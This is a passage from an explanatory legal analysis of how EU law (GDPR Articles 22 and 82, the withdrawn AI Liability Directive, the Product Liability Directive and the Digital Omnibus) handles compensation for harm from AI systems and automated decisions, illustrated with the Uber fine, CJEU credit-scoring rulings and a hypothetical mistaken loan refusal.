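OpenAI responded that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, and that it had since added online search, which improves accuracy. ChatGPT also displays a warning that it can make mistakes, but the warning does not make the statement about Holmen any more accurate. According to noyb, OpenAI said in an earlier dispute over a public figure's date of birth that it could block certain answers but not correct the date inside the model. A company might also argue that less accuracy is required of a chatbot because its purpose is to generate plausible text. That is reasonable for a short story but not for an answer about who someone is, especially when the company promotes its product as a way to find things out.

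Holmen's complaint asked for a correction and a fine, not damages. To win compensation, he would have to go to court and prove harm. He said he was most afraid that somebody might read the answer and believe it. That fear would be well founded if another person had received the same answer. If he alone had seen it, a court might treat the risk as hypothetical, although his own distress at reading it could still count. Chatbots often give different answers to the same question, so anyone in his position would be wise to save the conversation.

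### Uber and the rules on automated decisions

The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reported in October 2026 that the Dutch authority had fined Uber €824,990,000 over its deactivation of drivers' accounts. Software temporarily deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or low customer reviews, and permanently deactivated them if the reviews stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were blocked. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the infringements and appealed against the fine.

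Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person has the right to human intervention, to give their view and to contest the decision. A company cannot avoid the article by having an employee approve the software's recommendations if that employee has no real influence on the outcome.

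It is harder to determine who made an automated decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would lack protection, because the agency could deny having made a decision and the bank would not know how the score was calculated. The same reasoning could apply to a supplier whose AI ranks job applicants, if employers routinely reject those with low rankings.

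In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, in a form she could understand. A complex formula is not enough, but showing how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to an authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

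This right to an explanation helps a claimant find out whether a decision was automated and whether the data behind it were wrong. An unlawful refusal can itself be grounds for a claim, as in *Brillen Rottler*.

### What an Uber driver would still have to prove

If the fine is upheld on appeal, it will go to the Dutch state. Each driver who wants compensation has to make a separate claim, and the authority's decision helps prove only part of that claim.

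Suppose Uber's software flagged a driver for suspected fraud and blocked his account for three weeks. He would first have to show that this happened and that no human had meaningfully reviewed the decision. Uber's records should show who or what made it. The GDPR has no rule that makes an authority's findings binding in a later damages case, though a civil court would presumably take them seriously.

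He would then have to prove damage. The court could use his past income to calculate his lost earnings. Distress at an accusation of fraud, or at being unable to reach anyone who could reconsider it, would be non-material damage.

Causation could be the main obstacle. The infringement is the lack of meaningful human review, not the deactivation itself, so Uber could argue that an employee with the same evidence would also have blocked the driver, who would have lost the money anyway. That argument is stronger against a driver whose reviews had been bad for months than against one whom the software wrongly suspected of fraud. Even a driver who would have lost his account anyway might claim for the distress of having no chance to answer the accusation. Linking lost income to Uber's failure to provide enough information would be harder still. Some of the claims may also be too late, because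 Dutch and French law generally allow five years from when a claimant knew the relevant facts.

Uber drivers have sued over automated deactivation before. In February 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to reinstate and compensate six drivers, but it ruled by default, without hearing Uber's defence. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard both sides in another case and found that Uber had made automated decisions about several drivers it suspected of fraud. It described the human role as little more than symbolic and ordered Uber to explain the decisions. When Uber did not fully comply, a court held that it owed the drivers €584,000 in penalties. The penalties were a sanction for disobeying the order, not compensation for harm.

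### Awards so far

No European court appears to have awarded damages under Article 82 for content that a generative AI system produced. In July 2026 Computer Weekly reported that no victim of Grok's deepfakes had yet received redress, and Asato's claim is still undecided.

People have had more success against automated decisions. The clearest award appears to be from April 2025, when the regional court in Bayreuth ordered SCHUFA to pay a man €3,000 for non-material damage because its scoring had infringed Article 22. That is thirty times the Bundesgerichtshof's figure for mere loss of control. The judgment is first-instance and does not bind other courts. It also concerned a statistical credit score, which counts as AI only on a broad definition. But Article 22 applies to any automated processing, so a claimant refused by a more advanced system could rely on the same reasoning.

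## The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and proposals to use Article 82 instead

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, but it later withdrew the proposal. The EU did adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which allows compensation for distress only in narrow circumstances. People seeking compensation for distress caused by AI therefore have to rely more on Article 82, and several scholars have suggested how courts could make it more useful.

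### What the directive would have changed

In most EU countries, someone who seeks damages outside a contract must prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused them harm. The European Commission argued in the memorandum to its *AI Liability Directive* (2022) that AI's complexity and opacity can make this too difficult or expensive for victims to prove.

The proposal had two main measures. It would have let courts order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system if the claimant made a plausible case that the system had caused damage. If the company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care, unless the company proved otherwise. High-risk systems are those that the EU's AI Act regulates most strictly short of a ban, such as software for credit scoring or recruitment.

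The other measure was a rebuttable presumption of causation, which the defendant could disprove. For example, if an employer used AI to rank job applicants and ignored a legal duty to monitor the system, a rejected applicant would have to prove that breach and that her low ranking cost her the job. If it was reasonably likely that the lack of monitoring led to the low ranking, the court would presume that it did, without requiring her to prove it.

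The Commission did not want to reverse the burden of proof altogether, because it feared that greater liability risks would hold back innovation. It also left national law to decide which harms deserve compensation. The proposal covered "any type of damage", but that would not have helped a distressed person in a country that does not compensate distress. Arpalı notes in *Judicial Uncertainties and Current Issues in the Compensation of Non-Material Damages* that, before the GDPR, German and Dutch courts typically awarded non-material damages only for serious interference with personality rights, while France and Belgium generally had no such minimum.

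### Why the Commission withdrew it

The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, saying it foresaw no agreement. The formal notice appeared in the Official Journal on 6 October 2025, according to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's web page tracking the proposal. The Commission had said it would consider another proposal or a different approach, but it does not appear to have presented either.

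In May 2025, the Parliament's committee on the internal market and consumer protection called the directive premature and unnecessary and recommended rejecting it. In the Commission's earlier consultation, most businesses opposed strict liability, which requires no fault, but rules making claims easier to prove had more support, particularly among smaller firms.

Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the proposal through the Parliament, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake that would mainly benefit large technology companies. Renard (2025), who was halfway through a master's thesis, *The future of AI liability in the European Union*, when the proposal was withdrawn, writes that the withdrawal left "notable gaps". A September 2024 study for the Parliament had recommended going further than the Commission by extending the directive to general-purpose AI and eventually replacing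 it with a regulation on liability for all software.

The committee's word "unnecessary" is fair for physical injuries, because the Product Liability Directive has similar rules to help claimants prove their case. It is much less convincing for harms that directive does not cover.

### What the Product Liability Directive covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable without fault for damage from defective products. Software counts as a product even if it runs in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

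Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but they can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, if proof is still excessively difficult, the court may require claimants to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, although a substantial modification can turn one of them into a new product. An AI model released in November 2026 and later changed only slightly would therefore stay under the 1985 directive.

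Article 6 limits damage to death and personal injury, damage to property unless the owner uses it only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. Personal injury includes psychological harm only if it is medically recognised. Recital 21 describes this as medically certified harm that affects a person's general state of health and could require treatment. Someone who develops clinical depression because of a defective chatbot might therefore qualify, but someone humiliated by one for months without becoming ill would not.

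A victim who suffers a listed type of damage can also claim for the resulting pain and suffering, as far as national law allows. But under Recital 24, privacy infringements, discrimination and pure economic loss "should not by themselves trigger liability". The same recital preserves compensation for these harms under other laws, and Recital 20 expressly preserves claims under the GDPR.

### A refused loan under the three laws

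Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because its AI system has confused her record with that of a namesake who defaulted. The woman spends several weeks upset and ashamed. No doctor diagnoses an illness, and she cannot prove a financial loss because a second bank soon lends her the money on the same terms.

She cannot get compensation under the Product Liability Directive, because her distress is not a medically recognised injury and the bank damaged none of her property. Even if the mix-up corrupted her data, the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, such as the bank's credit records.

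Under the AI Liability Directive, she could have asked a court to order the bank or the software's developer to disclose how the system matched records. If she then proved that the developer had neglected a legal duty to check the quality of its data, the court could have presumed that this caused the mistaken refusal. She would still have needed a national law that allows compensation for distress, so in Germany she might well have received no money even if she had won every argument about the software.

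Article 82 suits her much better. Her credit record is personal data and the bank is a controller. Attributing another person's debts to her probably infringes the accuracy principle, unless the bank took every reasonable step to prevent it. If no employee meaningfully reviewed the refusal, she can also rely on the rules on automated decisions. An access request should reveal the stranger's debts in her file. The bank might reply that an employee would have refused her too, but that answers only the complaint about automation, not the one about accuracy, because she would presumably have got the loan with an accurate record.

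The claimant can seek compensation without a medical diagnosis or serious distress. A German court might award her between €100, the amount suggested for mere loss of control over personal data, and €3,000, the amount the Bayreuth court awarded over an unlawful credit score.

Her claim would be much weaker if the bank had used the right record. Suppose an employee had properly reviewed the refusal, and the model had marked her down for a career break, a criterion that mostly disadvantages women. She might have a good case under equality law, but the bank could argue that it had followed every GDPR rule. If her company had applied for the loan instead, it would have no claim under Article 82, because the GDPR protects only living people. Article 82 cannot replace the AI Liability Directive in these respects, because the Directive would have covered any type of victim and could have helped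 claimants prove discrimination wherever national law made that a ground for fault-based damages.

### Getting evidence out of the company

Most of the scholars who want to strengthen Article 82 write about data leaks and online platforms, with AI as one example among others. Their suggestions also apply to AI because the central difficulty is the same. Arpalı, a law graduate of the University of Münster, proposes to ease proof by combining the accountability principle in Article 5(2), which requires the controller to show compliance, with a German procedural rule called the secondary burden of substantiation. Under the German rule, if the claimant cannot know the relevant facts and the defendant can, the defendant must make reasonable inquiries and answer in detail. If it does not, the court can treat the claimant's version as admitted.

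Courts in Oldenburg and Stuttgart have used this rule in cases about scraping, the automated collection of data from websites. The claimants could not know when the scraping had happened, so they could not know whether the GDPR already applied at the time. The courts held that the defendant had to give details about the date.

In the loan case, the woman would allege that the bank had confused her with someone else, and the bank would have to explain how its system matched records. This would achieve much of what the AI Liability Directive's disclosure orders were meant to do, without new legislation. It would not replace the directive's presumption of causation. Arpalı insists that the rule must not create a presumption of damage or causation, or let claimants search a company's files speculatively, and that courts must protect trade secrets. Courts in other countries may also have no equivalent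 rule, and although a claimant there could invoke the principle of effectiveness, that argument is harder to make than one based on an established procedure.

### Risk as a form of damage

The other difficulty is deciding what counts as damage. Arpalı would have claimants identify the protected interest that the infringement affected and explain how their reaction differs from everyday worries. Claimants who fear future misuse would also have to substantiate the risk, for instance by showing how sensitive the data are and how many people had access to them. This gives judges more guidance than the Court of Justice has. But it shares the weakness of Wurmnest's proposal, and Arpalı warns that excessive demands for concrete effects would indirectly reintroduce a threshold of seriousness.

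Stephan Mulders argues in *Risk and fundamental rights infringements as a form of 'damage'* (2025) that severity, the usual test for harm to personality rights, does not suit infringements of the GDPR. He proposes instead to define damage using established fundamental-rights norms and techniques for evaluating risk.

This could matter to the woman after the second bank has lent her the money, because a landlord or a phone company might also turn her away while the stranger's debts remain in her file. A court that accepted risk as damage could compensate her for that risk even if she did not worry about it. As the law stands, she would have a better claim if she said she was afraid, which rewards people for describing their feelings well.

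The objection to Mulders's approach is that almost any infringement creates some risk. If risk counts as damage, compensation could become almost automatic, which would be hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's rulings on bare infringements and hypothetical risks. The approach is therefore easiest to defend where the danger is specific and measurable, such as when a false debt appears in a file that other companies consult. It would be less help to someone who knows only that an AI company trained a model on their old posts.

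### Small awards and representative actions

Even a person with a strong claim may decide not to sue. If the woman expects €500, the risk of losing and having to pay the bank's lawyers may deter her. Arpalı worries that very low or symbolic awards could undermine the promise of full compensation.

A representative action spreads the cost of suing across many claimants. Suppose the bank's software confused the records of 40,000 customers, each of whom could expect €100 in compensation. A single lawsuit on behalf of all of them might recover €4 million. If it costs €600,000, that is €15 per customer. But if customers have to sign up first and only 5% do, the claim is worth €200,000, a third of what it costs to bring.

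It matters a great deal whether people have to join a collective lawsuit (opt-in) or are included unless they leave (opt-out). The EU's Representative Actions Directive largely leaves this choice to member states. The GDPR is more restrictive. Article 80 lets a non-profit body claim compensation for people who have given it a mandate, if national law allows this, but its paragraph on acting without a mandate does not mention compensation.

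Episcopo, van Duin and Jonkers, in *Towards Collective Redress for Data Harms under the GDPR*, argue that these rules nevertheless leave room for opt-out claims. They are mainly concerned with "business model violations", meaning large-scale unlawful processing at the core of a technology company's business. They borrow the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone's idea of "opacity loss", in which each additional piece of data lets a company infer more about a person and others like them, exposing them to manipulation and discrimination. The three scholars argue that only a collective action can deal with this harm properly, because a single user can hardly detect it, let alone prove it.

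That reasoning fits an AI company that unlawfully trains on millions of people's posts better than it fits the bank, whose customers can each point to a refused loan. The harm to those customers also varies, since someone who lost a house because of a refused mortgage has a far larger claim than someone who was turned down for a store card. A court could sort customers into groups, but in *Lloyd v Google* the UK Supreme Court blocked a mass claim under the older British statute because each person's damage needed individual proof. The German rule on loss of control would ease that problem, but it also makes mass claims easier to criticise as automatic payouts, because a court may award millions without hearing how the infringement affected anyone.

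### How the Digital Omnibus could narrow claims

A claim under Article 82 requires an infringement of the GDPR, so loosening its other rules would also reduce the number of people who can claim. The Commission proposed two separate regulations in November 2025, as Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes revisions to GDPR and other digital rules* explains. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, amends the AI Act and postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The other regulation, the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR and is still under negotiation.

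Its most disputed provision on AI is Article 88c, which would let companies rely on their legitimate interests when they use personal data to develop and operate AI. In April 2026 member states opposed the article, a position the news agency reported under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The compromise text of May still left it out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). But on 21 October the Council, which represents the member states, announced a negotiating position that includes a version of the article, now numbered Article 88bis.

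noyb (2026) calls this a "digital expropriation". It reads the text as a presumption that a company's interests override those of the people concerned whenever it processes data "in the context of AI", even if they were never its customers and the data are decades old. The Council added references to the right to object and to companies' organisational duties, but noyb points out that both would apply anyway. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, quotes a milder description of the change, as a clarification of the lawful ground for processing that keeps appropriate safeguards. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) likewise reports that companies would still rely on the existing Article 6, with a right to object, but considers that legal basis shaky.

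If noyb's reading is right, people who object to the use of their data for training would lose the most. Today they can argue that their interests outweigh the company's. A presumption in the company's favour would make that much harder, and they might have a claim only if the company ignored their objection. The woman with the refused loan would be in a better position, because a company with a lawful ground for using data must still keep the data accurate. It must also still keep the data secure.

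The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that the same information could be personal data for one company but not for another that cannot identify anyone from it. An AI developer that trained on coded patient records could then have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it, and patients would have had no claim under Article 82. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The Council has rejected it.

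The Commission's proposal would also have allowed a company to treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made it. That would weaken the woman's complaint about the lack of human review, though not her complaint about the stranger's debts.

In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, called in March for rejecting the whole proposal, even though an early compromise had removed several of the changes it feared most. The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. It will then negotiate the final text with the Council, so the definition of personal data and the rule on AI training could still change.
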